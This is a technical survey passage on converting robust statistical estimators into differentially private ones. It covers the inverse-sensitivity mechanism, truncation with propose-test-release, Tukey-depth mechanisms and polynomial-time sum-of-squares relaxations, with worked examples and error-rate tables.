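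*Perturbed M-Estimation* (Slavkovic and Molinari, 2021) uses objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term and a quadratic penalty to the loss and publishes the minimiser. The standard privacy proof needs a continuous second derivative, so the paper replaces Huber's loss with (k²/2) ln cosh(2z/k), whose slope stays between −k and k. At ε = 0.1 with pure privacy, the method had lower error than the competing private methods on a staff-survey dataset with only 30 observations, on 348,189 housing records and on simulated logistic regressions with 100 records. Slavkovic and Molinari call these results preliminary. In a few cases the optimiser did not converge, and the privacy guarantee covers only runs that converge. The method still needs bounds on the explanatory variables.

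*Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) proves a concentrated differential privacy guarantee for objective perturbation with Huber's loss itself, despite the loss's corner. It also derives two equations for the estimator's error on suitably random data. Solving them with and without the noise gives the exact amount of error that privacy adds.

Influence functions remain useful when the estimator has several stages. *PrivATE* (2025) uses one to build private confidence intervals for the average effect of a treatment. Its estimator fits models of the outcome and of who receives treatment, then averages a corrected score over the records. *PrivATE* sets the noise from the influence function of that final average alone. This is justified only if the fitted models are stable enough that their dependence on each record is negligible.

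## Converting any robust estimator into a private one

Propose-test-release, smooth sensitivity and Avella-Medina's formula all add noise to an estimate, and each needs a noise scale that is small but still protects privacy on every dataset. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism needs no such scale. It scores each possible answer by how many records would have to be replaced for the estimator to give that answer, then draws an answer with the exponential mechanism. A robust estimator moves far only after many replacements, so distant answers score badly and the draw almost always lands near the estimate.

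### Scoring answers by replaced records

For an estimator A, a dataset X and a finite set of possible answers, the procedure has three steps.

1. For each answer y, find the dataset closest to X on which A outputs y. The score s(X, y) is the number of records in which that dataset differs from X.
2. Give y the weight exp(−ε · s(X, y)/2).
3. Draw one answer with probability proportional to its weight, and publish it.

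The estimate A(X) scores 0, so it has the largest weight. The score has sensitivity 1 for any estimator A. Suppose X and X′ are neighbours, and Y is the dataset closest to X on which A outputs y. Y differs from X′ in at most one more record than from X, so s(X′, y) ≤ s(X, y) + 1. Swapping X and X′ gives s(X, y) ≤ s(X′, y) + 1. The exponential mechanism is therefore ε-private on every dataset, with δ = 0.

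This argument doesn't use robustness, which matters only for accuracy. Suppose the data holder applies the mechanism to the sample mean, clipped to [−100, 100]. Because records are unbounded, changing one can move the mean anywhere, so every answer scores at most 1. At ε = 0.1 the weights differ by no more than 5 per cent. The output is still private, but it is close to uniform over the range and therefore useless as an estimate of the mean.

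*Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (Asi and Duchi, 2020) uses a rounded count to show how a stable statistic benefits from the inverse-sensitivity mechanism. Suppose exactly 23,000 of 100,000 people smoke and the data holder wants to publish the number of complete thousands, 23. Changing one smoker's record lowers the answer to 22, so the local sensitivity is 1, and smooth sensitivity adds noise of scale 20 at ε = 0.1. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism scores each output by how many records would have to change to produce it, so 23 scores 0, 22 scores 1 and 24 scores 1,000. At the same ε, it outputs 23 about 51 per cent of the time and 22 almost all the rest.

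### Why continuous answers need a smoothing radius

When the answer can be any real number, the weights define a probability density, which gives no probability to any single point. This causes problems when the estimator is very stable. Suppose all 100,000 records equal 3. The median stays at 3 until someone replaces about half of them, so every other value scores about 50,000 and gets the same weight. Since the single point 3 has no probability, the output is uniform over [−100, 100]. Alabi and colleagues' widened variant avoids this failure.

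Asi and Duchi's general remedy is to choose a smoothing radius ρ and define the score as the number of replacements needed to bring A within ρ of y. The candidates are all the values within ρ of the estimator's permitted range. With ρ = 0.001 in the example, every value from 2.999 to 3.001 scores 0. That interval has weight 0.002, while the rest of the range has total weight 200 · e^(−2,500). The score still has sensitivity 1, by the same argument.

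### From a robustness guarantee to a private estimate

Asi and colleagues proved that robustness alone makes the smoothed mechanism accurate. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024) independently found the same conversion at about the same time in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*.

Suppose A is deterministic and its outputs are vectors of d numbers with length at most R. For data from a distribution with parameter μ, suppose A is robust at fraction η, with error α and failure probability β. Choose a smoothing radius ρ no larger than α, and let

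K = (2/ε) · (d ln(R/ρ + 1) + ln(1/β)).

If ηn ≥ K, the smoothed mechanism is ε-private, and its output lies within 4α of μ with probability at least 1 − 2β. With ρ = α, the estimator has to tolerate a corrupted fraction of (d ln(R/α) + ln(1/β))/(εn), up to a factor of 2.

The sensitivity argument already gives privacy. For accuracy, consider how likely the mechanism is to draw a candidate that scores K or more. Every value within ρ of A(X) scores 0, so the total weight is at least the volume of a ball of radius ρ. All candidates lie in a ball of radius R + ρ, and those that score K or more have weight at most e^(−εK/2) per unit of volume. The ratio of the two volumes is (R/ρ + 1)^d, so

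Pr[score ≥ K] ≤ e^(−εK/2) · (R/ρ + 1)^d = β.

Suppose the output y scores less than K. Then there is a dataset X′ that differs from X in fewer than K records and for which A(X′) is within ρ of y. Since K ≤ ηn, A(X′) is within α of μ by robustness, except with probability β over the draw of X. So y is within α + ρ ≤ 2α of μ.

This is better than the stated 4α. Asi and colleagues, and Brown in the lecture notes, compare y with A(X) and then A(X) with μ, which uses the robustness guarantee three times. Hopkins and colleagues use the shorter argument.

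The logarithm of R/ρ comes from searching a continuous range. Brown explains it by analogy with the ln |H| term that arises when the exponential mechanism chooses from a finite set H of candidates. In d dimensions, the range holds about (R/ρ)^d balls of radius ρ, and this number takes the place of |H|. Pure privacy requires some bound on R, though approximate privacy can remove this requirement.

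Requiring A to be deterministic multiplies the error by at most a constant factor. Hopkins and colleagues replace a randomised estimator with a deterministic one that outputs a point from a small ball containing at least half of the original's output distribution.

The private estimator is also robust. If an adversary replaces m records before the mechanism runs, X′ differs from the clean sample in fewer than K + m records, and the same proof works as long as K + m ≤ ηn.

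### What the conversion gives for the median

In the running example d = 1, R = 100 and ε = 0.1. With ρ = 0.001 and β = 0.01,

K = 20 · (ln 100,001 + ln 100) = 20 · (11.51 + 4.61), or about 323 records.

Replacing 323 records corrupts a fraction 0.0032 of the data and moves the median of a normal sample by at most about 0.008, since neighbouring values near the centre are 0.000025 apart. Adding ρ gives 0.009, so the published number lies within 0.009 of the sample median with probability at least 99 per cent.

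With a total privacy loss of 0.2, propose-test-release needed a noise scale of 0.035 even at the smallest workable b, and Laplace noise of that scale exceeds 0.16 one time in a hundred. With a total privacy loss of 0.1, the noise scale was 0.14, and one draw in a hundred exceeds 0.64, about 70 times the new bound. The new bound also holds with δ = 0.

The improvement comes from how the score accounts for unlikely datasets. Propose-test-release has to add enough noise to cover a gap beside the median that 138 replacements could open. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism gives a value on the far side of such a gap little weight, because moving the median there takes 138 replacements.

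Even 0.009 is pessimistic, because the proof allows for a dataset on which every value outside the smoothing radius scores only K. On a normal sample, the output's density is nearly uniform within 0.001 of the sample median and beyond that falls exponentially with scale 2/(0.4εn), or 0.0005. The output is typically 0.0008 from the sample median, and 99 per cent of draws fall within 0.003 of it. Privacy raises the median's standard error of 0.004 by about 3 per cent. Without smoothing, the density is almost exactly that of Chaudhuri and Hsu's method for the median.

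The distance from the true μ also includes sampling error, which is below 0.010 in 99 per cent of samples. So α is about 0.018, and the output is within 0.019 of μ with probability at least 98 per cent. The stated error bound of 4α would be 0.073. If an adversary has also replaced 1,000 records, the bound of 0.019 rises to 0.044.

A very small radius ρ increases K only slightly, since cutting ρ from 0.001 to 0.00001 adds only 92 records. A large ρ can make the output much less accurate. With ρ = α = 0.018, which the theorem permits, the output is nearly uniform within 0.018 of the sample median, and its typical error is more than twice the sampling error. Asi and Duchi suggest setting ρ to an inverse power of n that is well below 1/√n.

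With the same ρ, β and R, each extra coordinate of μ adds 230 records to K. Asi and colleagues prove that the Tukey median, a many-dimensional version of the median, is robust when up to 5 per cent of records are corrupted. At ε = 0.1 and with 100,000 records, K reaches that limit when μ has 21 coordinates.

### Using the whole error profile

The formula for K includes the full range R, even though an estimator facing 323 replaced records out of 100,000 is nowhere near its breakdown point. Hopkins and colleagues give a finer bound that uses the error profile α(η) at every corruption level. Choose a level η₀ and set the smoothing radius to α(η₀). The output lies within 2α(η₀) of μ, with probability at least 1 − 2β, if for every η from η₀ to 1

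ηn ≥ (2/ε) · (d ln(2α(η)/α(η₀)) + ln(1/β) + O(ln(ηn))).

They use weights exp(−ε · s), which give 2ε-privacy, and the formula here halves the exponent to give ε-privacy. The proof is similar to the one above. A candidate that scores ηn lies within α(η₀) + α(η) of μ, and so within 2α(η). The volume of all such candidates is at most (2α(η)/α(η₀))^d times that of the ball of candidates that score 0, and each has weight e^(−εηn/2). Summing over all scores above η₀n gives the last logarithm.

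For the mean of d-dimensional normal data with identity covariance, a good robust estimator has error of order α + η when η is below one half and n is at least of order d/α². For larger η, its error is at most of order R. Take η₀ = α. Just above η₀ the ratio of errors is a constant, so the condition requires n to be of order (d + ln(1/β))/(αε). Near η = 1 the ratio is about R/α, but ηn is almost the whole dataset, so the condition requires n to be only of order d ln(R/α)/ε. The first theorem requires n to be of order d ln(R/α)/(αε), because it combines the small η of the first case with the large volume of the second. With d = 20, α = 0.1, R = 100 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, the first theorem requires about 14,000 records and the finer bound about 3,400. The finer bound doesn't help in the one-dimensional running example, because its smoothing radius is larger than the sampling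 error.

Even the finer bound can be loose. Suppose the aim is to estimate every coordinate of a normal mean to within α. The volume calculation then uses a cube, and the resulting bound requires about d/(αε) records for privacy, in addition to the term for the range. An adversary who corrupts a fraction η of the records can shift one coordinate by about η, but cannot shift all d coordinates that far at once without making the corruption detectable. The set of reachable estimates is therefore much smaller than the cube. By measuring this set instead, Hopkins and colleagues reduce the requirement to about √d/(αε) + d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)), but their analysis depends on the particular estimator.

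### Common error rates after conversion

Replacing η in a known robust rate with the fraction the theorem requires gives the private rate. That fraction is roughly the number of unknown parameters divided by nε. The table omits constants and logarithms, including those of R and β. The dimension of the data is d, the standard deviation of the regression noise is σ, and the number of non-zero coefficients in a sparse regression is k.

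| Problem | Robust error at corruption η | η used | Private error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, normal data | √(d/n) + η | d/(nε) | √(d/n) + d/(nε) |
| Mean, bounded covariance | √(d/n) + √η | d/(nε) | √(d/n) + √(d/(nε)) |
| Covariance, normal data | d/√n + η | d²/(nε) | d/√n + d²/(nε) |
| Linear regression, normal data | σ(√(d/n) + η) | d/(nε) | σ(√(d/n) + d/(nε)) |
| Sparse regression, normal data | σ(√(k/n) + η) | k/(nε) | σ(√(k/n) + k/(nε)) |
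| Leading principal component, normal data | √(d/n) + η | d/(nε) | √(d/n) + d/(nε) |

Asi and colleagues work out all of these except the bounded-covariance case. That case follows from Hopkins and colleagues' observation that, under bounded covariance, an error of α allows a corrupted fraction of order α². The rates for normal means and covariances were already known. For regression and principal components, Asi and colleagues believe theirs are the first near-optimal rates under pure privacy. The best earlier pure-privacy result for principal components had an error of order d²/(nε). The sparse case needs a modified mechanism, because searching over all d coefficients would bring back the factor d.

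The shape of the data matters more than any other entry in the table. In the running example 1/(nε) is 0.0001, far below the sampling error of 0.003, so privacy adds almost no error for normal data. If the holder knew only that the variance was at most 1, the corresponding term would be √0.0001, or 0.01, about three times the sampling error. Both terms shrink as 1/√n, so more data does not change that ratio. The private estimator needs about 1/ε times as many records, here ten times as many, to match the accuracy of an ordinary one.

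In regression, the natural error measure depends on the covariance of the explanatory variables, but the mechanism has to compute its score without knowing that covariance. Asi and colleagues smooth in ordinary distance, assume known limits on the covariance, and show that the error in the natural measure grows by only a constant factor. The number of records needed then depends on the logarithm of κ, the ratio of those limits. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) traces this dependence to volume. A ball that is safe in every direction is too small in most of them, so fewer candidates have low scores, and the mechanism needs on the order of d ln κ/(αε) records. Estimating the covariance robustly and then holding it fixed does not fix this, because the score loses its sensitivity bound when the estimate changes with the data. The 2025 work instead measures closeness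 with the covariance of the modified dataset, so that replacing a record affects both closeness and covariance through the same count.

### Earlier uses of the score

The score predates the theorem. Asi and Duchi report that McSherry and Talwar considered it in 2007 but left it out of their paper on the exponential mechanism. Steinke's *Beyond Global Sensitivity via Inverse Sensitivity* dates the first published examples to 2011 and 2013. In the 2013 example, Aaron Johnson and Vitaly Shmatikov used the score for genomic data. Asi and Duchi named the mechanism and gave its first general analysis in 2020. Hopkins and colleagues say their result generalises work from 2019 and 2020 that used similar scores with particular robust estimators.

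Asi and Duchi studied how accurate a private answer can be on a given dataset rather than on the worst one. They measure difficulty by the local modulus of continuity ω(X; k), the largest change in the statistic from replacing up to k records of X. For every dataset X there is another dataset X′ such that every ε-private mechanism has expected error of at least a constant fraction of ω(X; 1/ε) on X or X′. X′ serves the same purpose as the distribution G in Chaudhuri and Hsu's lower bound. In the running example, ω(X; 10) for the median is about 0.00025, and the unsmoothed mechanism's typical error is about 0.0005.

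The upper bounds depend on the statistic. When the set of outputs is finite, a mechanism is called unbiased if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. On every dataset, the inverse-sensitivity mechanism run at 4ε returns the exact answer at least as often as any unbiased ε-private mechanism. For general real-valued statistics, the mechanism may need a privacy parameter larger by a factor of order ln n to match the lower bound, and Asi and Duchi concede that a parameter this large gives weak protection. A constant factor is enough for statistics such as the mean and median, where moving the answer further never requires replacing fewer records, provided that ω does not grow too quickly with k.

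The private median has the same limiting distribution as the ordinary median if ε stays well above ln n/√n. This is a quadratic improvement over smooth sensitivity, which needs ε above n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. Asi and Duchi measure error relative to the sample statistic, mostly for statistics that are a single number. The conversion theorem also bounds the distance from the true parameter, in any dimension, and the only property of the estimator it uses is its robustness.

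The result is black-box only in that sense, because the data holder still has to compute the score. For an arbitrary program, this could mean searching exponentially or even infinitely many datasets, according to *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*. The median is an easy case. After sorting the records, the data holder finds, for each k, the values that score exactly k, which form one interval on each side of the median. The data holder then draws k with probability proportional to the total length of its intervals times e^(−εk/2), and draws a point uniformly from those intervals. The calculation takes O(n log n) time. Other problems need special methods, and *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses both the slow general conversion and a polynomial-time version to make robust Bayesian estimators private.

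### Joining the score to Laplace noise

When every dataset is as sensitive as the worst one, the inverse-sensitivity mechanism has no advantage over Laplace noise, and Steinke's general accuracy bound is worse than the Laplace mechanism's by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. *Unifying Laplace Mechanism with Instance Optimality in Differential Privacy* (Durfee, 2025) closes this gap for statistics with a single real value by changing the last step of the draw. After choosing an interval, the mechanism draws a point from an exponential density that falls by a factor of e^(ε/2) from the near end of the interval to the far end.

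The resulting density is a Laplace distribution whose scale on each interval is proportional to the interval's length. The noise therefore scales with local sensitivity, and the mechanism still satisfies pure differential privacy. Durfee's proof treats the density as an exponential mechanism whose score rises linearly across each interval instead of in steps, and shows that this new score also has sensitivity 1. For statistics like the median, the new mechanism is at least as likely as the one with the stepped score to return a value within any given distance of the estimate.

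The gain in accuracy depends on ε. If all the intervals have equal length, the average error falls by about 8 per cent at ε = 2 but by only 0.02 per cent at ε = 0.1. If their length equals the global sensitivity, the new mechanism is exactly a Laplace mechanism with twice the noise that ε-privacy usually requires. Because of symmetry, this special case is ε/2-private. Durfee argues that even without symmetry the guarantee is nearly as strong as ε/2-privacy when an analyst publishes many statistics and adds up their privacy losses.

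Durfee considers a smoothing radius generally unnecessary here, because the density already decreases with distance from the estimate. This is true for ordinary samples, but if all 100,000 records equal 3, the only intervals with any length are the two on either side of 3, which take about 50,000 replacements to reach. The density falls by only 5 per cent across each of them, so the output again spreads over almost the whole of [−100, 100]. A data holder who cannot rule out such a dataset still needs a positive ρ.

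## Converting when the parameter has no known range

In the running example, the pure conversion relied on μ lying between −100 and 100. Many data holders don't know such a bound R, and for a covariance or a regression coefficient, even a rough guess may be hard to justify. Approximate privacy removes the need for a bound, but the privacy proof then depends on how the estimator behaves on atypical datasets.

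### Why pure privacy needs a bound

Chaudhuri and Hsu's lower bound already ruled out an infinite R for a single number. A packing argument, which Hopkins and colleagues credit to Moritz Hardt and Kunal Talwar, gives the price of R in d dimensions. Suppose an ε-private estimator lands within α of the true μ at least half the time, for every μ of length at most R. At least (R/2α)^d possible means fit in that range with every pair more than 2α apart, so the balls of radius α around them do not overlap. For each of these means, some dataset makes the estimator land in its ball with probability at least one half. Changing at most n records turns any dataset into any other. By group privacy, then, on one fixed dataset the output lands in each ball with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

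n ≥ (d ln(R/2α) − ln 2)/ε.

If R is infinite, no n is large enough. The n required for a finite R can be small, about 78 records in the running example with α = 0.01. Someone with 100,000 records who wants to estimate one number could set R = 10^100 and lose almost nothing. But the bound multiplies the logarithm by the dimension, so with 1,000 coordinates, R = 100 requires about 85,000 records and R = 10^100 requires about 2.3 million.

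The basic conversion fails without R because estimators have breakdown points. Replacing half the records can move the median anywhere, so no value scores above about 50,000. Each unit of length on the line therefore has weight at least e^(−2,500). Since the line is infinite, its total weight is infinite, and the mechanism's formula no longer defines a probability distribution.

### Discarding high-scoring candidates

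Asi and colleagues solve this with a truncated inverse-sensitivity mechanism, which gives a candidate with score s the usual weight exp(−εs/2) if s ≤ K and zero weight otherwise. For the median, any K well below 50,000 leaves a bounded interval of candidates.

The cut costs pure privacy. One changed record can raise a candidate's score from K to K + 1, so a value that was possible on X becomes impossible on its neighbour X′. The parameter δ has to cover the total probability of these edge candidates. If K replacements can move the estimator by at most 2B, the edge candidates all lie within 2B + ρ of the estimate, where ρ is the smoothing radius. With ρ = 2B, their volume is at most 2^d times that of the ball of candidates that score 0, so

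Pr[edge] ≤ 2^d · e^(−εK/2).

This is below δ when K is at least (2/ε)(d ln 2 + ln(1/δ)), or 290 records in the running example. (The published condition is about half as large, because its proof uses exp(−εs) where the definition has exp(−εs/2).)

Unlike the proof for the pure conversion, this privacy proof uses robustness to limit the estimator's movement to 2B. A robust estimator is guaranteed to stay within that limit only on typical samples.

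### A leak on eleven records

An example with eleven records shows the damage. Let K = 2, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and let X contain eight records equal to 0 and three equal to 1,000. The median is the sixth smallest record, and it stays at 0 after any two replacements because at least six zeros remain. The cut therefore keeps only the values from −1 to 1, so the output always lies in that range.

Changing one person's record from 0 to 1,000 gives a dataset X′ with seven zeros and four records equal to 1,000. Replacing two of the zeros with any number y between 0 and 1,000 makes y the sixth smallest record, so every value up to 1,001 survives the cut. The interval from −1 to 1 has weight 2, and the rest has weight 1,000 · e^(−0.1), or about 905. The output exceeds 1 with probability 99.8 per cent on X′ and never on X, so an output of 500 reveals that the dataset was X′.

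A larger K doesn't help, because the gap can grow too. For example, with K = 290, a dataset of 100,000 records could have 50,290 equal to 0 and the rest equal to a billion. Changing one zero to a billion lets the candidates spread over the whole gap, where their total weight is a billion times e^(−14.5), or about 500. The output again falls outside the neighbourhood of 0 more than 99 per cent of the time. Assuming that the limit of 2B holds everywhere is therefore not enough to make the mechanism private.

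### Testing how far the estimator can move

Asi and colleagues check the limit privately before they sample. They start from an estimator that is robust at fraction η with error α, and set K = ηn/2 − 1 and B = 2α. They call a dataset bad if K + 1 replacements can move the estimate by more than B.

1. Count the records that someone would have to replace to turn X into a bad dataset.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the count. If the result is at most 2 ln(1/min(δ, β))/ε, refuse to answer.
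3. Otherwise sample from the truncated mechanism at privacy parameter ε/2, with ρ = 2B.

This is propose-test-release, except that the proposed bound is on how far the estimate can move when many records change, rather than on local sensitivity. Both eleven-record datasets are bad, since three replacements can move either median by 1,000. Their counts are therefore zero, and with δ = 0.000001 each passes the test about once in two million runs.

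Typical samples pass. If X is typical, any two datasets within ηn/2 replacements of each other, one of which is within ηn/2 of X, both lie within ηn of X. Robustness puts both estimates within α of μ, so they are at most 2α apart. The procedure is (ε, δ)-private on every dataset, and its output is within 7α of μ with probability at least 1 − 2β, provided that

η ≥ 8(d + ln(1/min(δ, β)))/(nε).

The theorem requires only ordinary robustness on typical samples, but the estimator must withstand many replaced records. In the running example, the median must withstand about 1,185, compared with 323 for the pure conversion with R = 100. Including sampling error, α is about 0.04, so the guaranteed error is 0.28. The theorem requires the median to withstand fewer replaced records than the pure conversion does only if the pure conversion would need an R above about 10^20.

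### Estimators that are stable on every dataset

Hopkins and colleagues instead require the estimator to have worst-case robustness up to some fraction η\*, and allow it to output REJECT. If the estimator accepts a dataset X, then on every dataset that differs from X in less than a fraction η\* of its records, it must either output REJECT or give an estimate within α(η\*) of its estimate on X. The condition covers every accepted X, however implausible.

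The plain median fails this condition, as the example with eleven records shows. When the variance is known to be 1, we can fix this by outputting the median if at least 80 per cent of the records lie within 2 of it, and REJECT otherwise. If two accepted datasets differ in less than 10 per cent of their records, some unchanged record lies within 2 of both medians, so the medians are at most 4 apart. About 95 per cent of a normal sample lies within 2 of its median, so a typical sample is still accepted after an adversary corrupts a tenth of it.

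A candidate's score now counts replacements needed to reach an *accepted* dataset that gives roughly that answer. The mechanism finds the lowest score T of any candidate, and refuses if T is large. Otherwise it samples, with weights exp(−εs), from candidates that score below 0.3η\*n. The worst-case condition confines all of these candidates, and those just past the cut, to one ball of radius 2α(η\*), which bounds the edge's volume. On typical data the output is within 2α(η₀) of the truth, with probability at least 1 − β, if n is at least a constant times

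max over η from η₀ to η\* of [d ln(2α(η)/α(η₀)) + ln(1/β) + ln(ηn)]/(ηε), plus ln(1/δ)/(η\*ε).

The maximum is taken only up to η\* instead of 1, so the formula no longer depends on the breakdown point or R. For the repaired median with η\* = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and a target error of 0.04, the proof's constants require about 40,000 records, and the total privacy loss is about 3ε.

The lemma's proof suggests a rule for refusing that starts the chance of an answer at 1 and multiplies it by e^(−ε) for each extra record in T. The first step alone breaks the guarantee, because at ε = 0.1 it raises the chance of refusal from zero to 9.5 per cent. The general theorem later in the paper uses a sound rule, in which the chance of refusal starts at δ and grows by a factor e^ε per record until it reaches one half, after which the chance of an answer shrinks by the same factor per record.

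### Means relative to an unknown covariance

The missing range is a bigger problem when the covariance Σ is also unknown. The natural error for a mean is then the Mahalanobis distance ‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ̂ − μ)‖, which measures the error in each direction in units of that direction's standard deviation. Without bounds on Σ, the data holder does not know how large a region to search. The methods known in 2021 for estimating Σ privately needed at least about d^(3/2) records, although about d are enough to estimate the mean itself.

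Brown, Gaboardi and colleagues (2021), in *Covariance-Aware Private Mean Estimation Without Private Covariance Estimation*, use the data to define the search region without publishing that region. They score a point by its Tukey depth, the smallest share of records on one side of any hyperplane through the point. Their restricted exponential mechanism samples only points of depth at least 1/4. For normal data, these points fill roughly an ellipsoid with the shape of the unknown covariance Σ.

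Changing one record changes the number of records on any side of a hyperplane by at most one, so the score has sensitivity 1 on every dataset. The danger lies entirely in the region's volume, which a few changed records can alter drastically. Brown and colleagues call a dataset unsafe if the mechanism's output distribution on it is not (ε, δ)-close to the distribution on some neighbour. They test privately that X is far from every unsafe dataset. X is more than k replacements from unsafe if, for some g > 0,

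[volume of depth ≥ t − k − 1 / volume of depth ≥ t + k + g + 1] · e^(−εg/2) ≤ δ,

with depth counted in records, t = n/4, and a small constant factor on δ. In words, the region must not balloon when the depth requirement drops a little.

In one dimension this is the truncated median again. The median reaches a value of depth 1/4 after about n/4 replacements, so the rule amounts to K = 25,000 for the 100,000 draws. A total ε of 0.1 gives the test and the sampling 0.05 each. The sample is more than 20,000 replacements from any unsafe dataset, and the test's threshold is 262, so refusals essentially never happen. The output scatters around the sample median with scale 0.001, which raises the median's standard error by about 6 per cent. This is far better than the 0.28 above because the analysis uses the actual shape of the depth regions and not just a limit on movement. The holder doesn't need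 to know the range of μ or the variance.

For normal data in d dimensions, the sample size is of order

d/α² + d ln(1/α)/(αε) + ln(1/δ)/ε,

leaving out the failure probability. The accuracy result depends on symmetry, since for skewed data the deepest point is a kind of median and may be far from the mean. For distributions with tails no heavier than a normal's, the paper offers a second estimator, which adds noise shaped by the sample covariance after a private check on the data. Its privacy term grows as 1/ε² and, in the formal theorem, with the cube of ln(1/δ).

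### Proposing a sensitivity as well as a region

Liu, Kong and Oh (2021), in *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions*, extend the same kind of test to scores that are unstable on bad data. To estimate a mean, they project the records onto each direction, trim both tails, and compute the mean and standard deviation of what remains. A candidate's score is its largest distance from the trimmed mean, in trimmed standard deviations, over all directions. Scoring one direction at a time needs fewer records than scoring by the distance to a d-dimensional robust estimate, which would require about d^(3/2)/(αε) records even for normal data with known covariance.

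This high-dimensional propose-test-release proposes a sensitivity Δ and a cutoff for the score, then tests whether X is far from every dataset on which sampling with these settings would violate privacy. If X passes, it samples a candidate whose score is below the cutoff, with probability proportional to exp(−ε · score/(4Δ)). The result is (ε, δ)-private for any dataset and any choice of score, Δ and cutoff, so a badly chosen Δ leads only to refusals or poor accuracy.

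Accuracy requires the sample to be resilient, meaning that deleting any fraction α of the records barely changes the mean or variance in any direction. Liu and colleagues write ρ₁ for the largest resulting error in the mean, in standard deviations. If the sample is resilient, the output's Mahalanobis error is at most 32ρ₁ once n is at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/(αε), again leaving out the failure probability. This bound still holds if up to a fraction α/5.5 of the records are corrupted. The constants are loose. Since ρ₁ is at least the full sample's error, which is typically about 0.003 in the running example, the bound there is about 0.1 at best.

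The same framework covers linear regression, covariance estimation, principal components and heavy-tailed data. For estimating the mean of a distribution with controlled k-th moments, the privacy term is d/(εα^(1 + 1/(k−1))), which matches a lower bound in the same paper.

### What each route pays for δ

As with the one-dimensional test, each method must remain safe after roughly ln(1/δ)/ε records change. The number of records this requires depends on the corruption level at which the method stops relying on its score. The table gives the resulting term, without constants, for a normal mean with target error α, and its value at α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001.

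| Route | What it assumes | Term in ln(1/δ) | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asi and colleagues | Robustness on typical samples | ln(1/δ)/(αε) | 13,800 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Robustness on every accepted dataset, up to η\* = 0.1 | ln(1/δ)/(η\*ε) | 1,380 |
| Brown and colleagues | A score with sensitivity 1 everywhere, and normal data for accuracy | ln(1/δ)/ε | 138 |
| Liu and colleagues | Resilient samples | ln(1/δ)/(αε) | 13,800 |

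Brown and colleagues cut at a fixed depth of 1/4, whatever accuracy they want. Asi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tie the cut to the target error α, so a more accurate answer requires more records, about ln(1/δ)/(αε), to tolerate ln(1/δ)/ε changed ones. The extra factor of 1/α is often harmless, because all four methods already need about d/(αε) records for the sampling step. The ln(1/δ)/(αε) requirement is larger only when ln(1/δ) exceeds d, which for δ = 0.000001 means fewer than 14 dimensions. None of the four methods is practical in high dimensions as described, and polynomial-time versions need further tools.

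## Running the conversion in polynomial time

For the median, the conversion only requires sorting the records. In d dimensions, two steps are hard even when the robust estimator is fast. First, computing a candidate's score means searching every dataset an adversary could produce for the nearest one on which the estimator's answer is close to that candidate. Second, the mechanism has to sample from the density those scores define. With R = 100, a target error of 0.1 and d = 1,000, a grid of candidates has about 10^3,000 points, and unless the density has a helpful shape, its weight could be anywhere among them.

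An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n and d. Polynomial-time versions of the conversion rely on a fact about corrupted data that also led to fast algorithms for robust estimation.

### Detecting corruption through the variance

Until 2016, the known robust estimators of a high-dimensional mean were either inaccurate or hard to compute, as Kamath explains. The Tukey median has error of order η when a fraction η of the samples is corrupted, but computing it is NP-hard. The coordinate-wise median is quick to compute, but its error grows as η√d in d dimensions.

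Suppose clean records are normal with identity covariance in 1,000 dimensions, and an adversary controls 1 per cent of the records. A typical clean record lies about √1,000, or 32, from the mean, so the adversary can place every bad record 32 away in a single direction v without any of them looking unusually distant. This moves the sample mean by 0.32 but raises the variance along v from 1 to about 11.

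Any large shift in the mean raises the variance in the direction of the shift. To move the mean by s, the bad records must be displaced by s/η on average, which adds about s²/η to the variance. If the variance is at most 1 + η ln(1/η) in every direction, then s is at most about η√ln(1/η), or 0.02 in the example. The argument also requires every large subset of the clean records to have roughly the right mean and covariance, which holds with high probability for about d/η² normally distributed records.

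The resulting algorithm is a filter.

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the records, and find the direction v with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is at most 1 plus a constant times η ln(1/η), output the mean.
3. Otherwise project the records onto v and find a distance beyond which far more of them lie than a normal distribution allows. Delete those records and return to step 1.

Each round deletes more bad records than good ones. Ilias Diakonikolas, Kamath and four co-authors published the first such method in 2016, with error of order √(d/n) + η√ln(1/η). Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala concurrently developed a method whose error also grows slowly with d. The same idea works for an unknown covariance, with fourth moments instead of variances, because a normal distribution's second moments determine its fourth moments.

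Having the filter does not make its score easy to compute, because its answer depends on a chain of deletions and the datasets that lead to a given answer have no simple description. Hopkins and co-authors instead express the variance argument as an optimisation problem.

### A relaxed score

Hopkins and colleagues write the search over datasets as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Given the data X and a budget of t replacements, the unknowns are a new dataset X′, its mean θ′ and a switch w_i for each record. The system requires that

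- w_i² = w_i, so each switch is 0 or 1,
- the switches add up to at least n − t,
- w_i X_i = w_i X′_i, so X′ keeps every record whose switch is 1, and
- X′ resembles a clean normal sample.

Solving such systems exactly is intractable in general. Instead, the sum-of-squares method searches for a pseudo-expectation, a rule that assigns a number to every polynomial up to a fixed degree, much as averaging over true solutions would. The rule must be linear, assign 1 to the constant 1, and never assign a negative number to a square. Every true solution gives such a rule, but some rules don't correspond to any solution. Finding such a rule is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time.

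The relaxed score of a candidate θ is the smallest t for which some pseudo-expectation satisfies the system and places θ′ within α of θ. The relaxation can only lower scores, so a candidate far from the truth might get a low one. The accuracy proof rules this out if every step also holds for pseudo-expectations. Such a proof can add and multiply inequalities and use the fact that squares are non-negative. Pravesh Kothari, Peter Manohar and Brian Hu Zhang had already found a proof of this kind for robust estimation of normal means. It shows that a candidate with score ηn lies within about η of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors, so the accuracy argument for the basic conversion still works.

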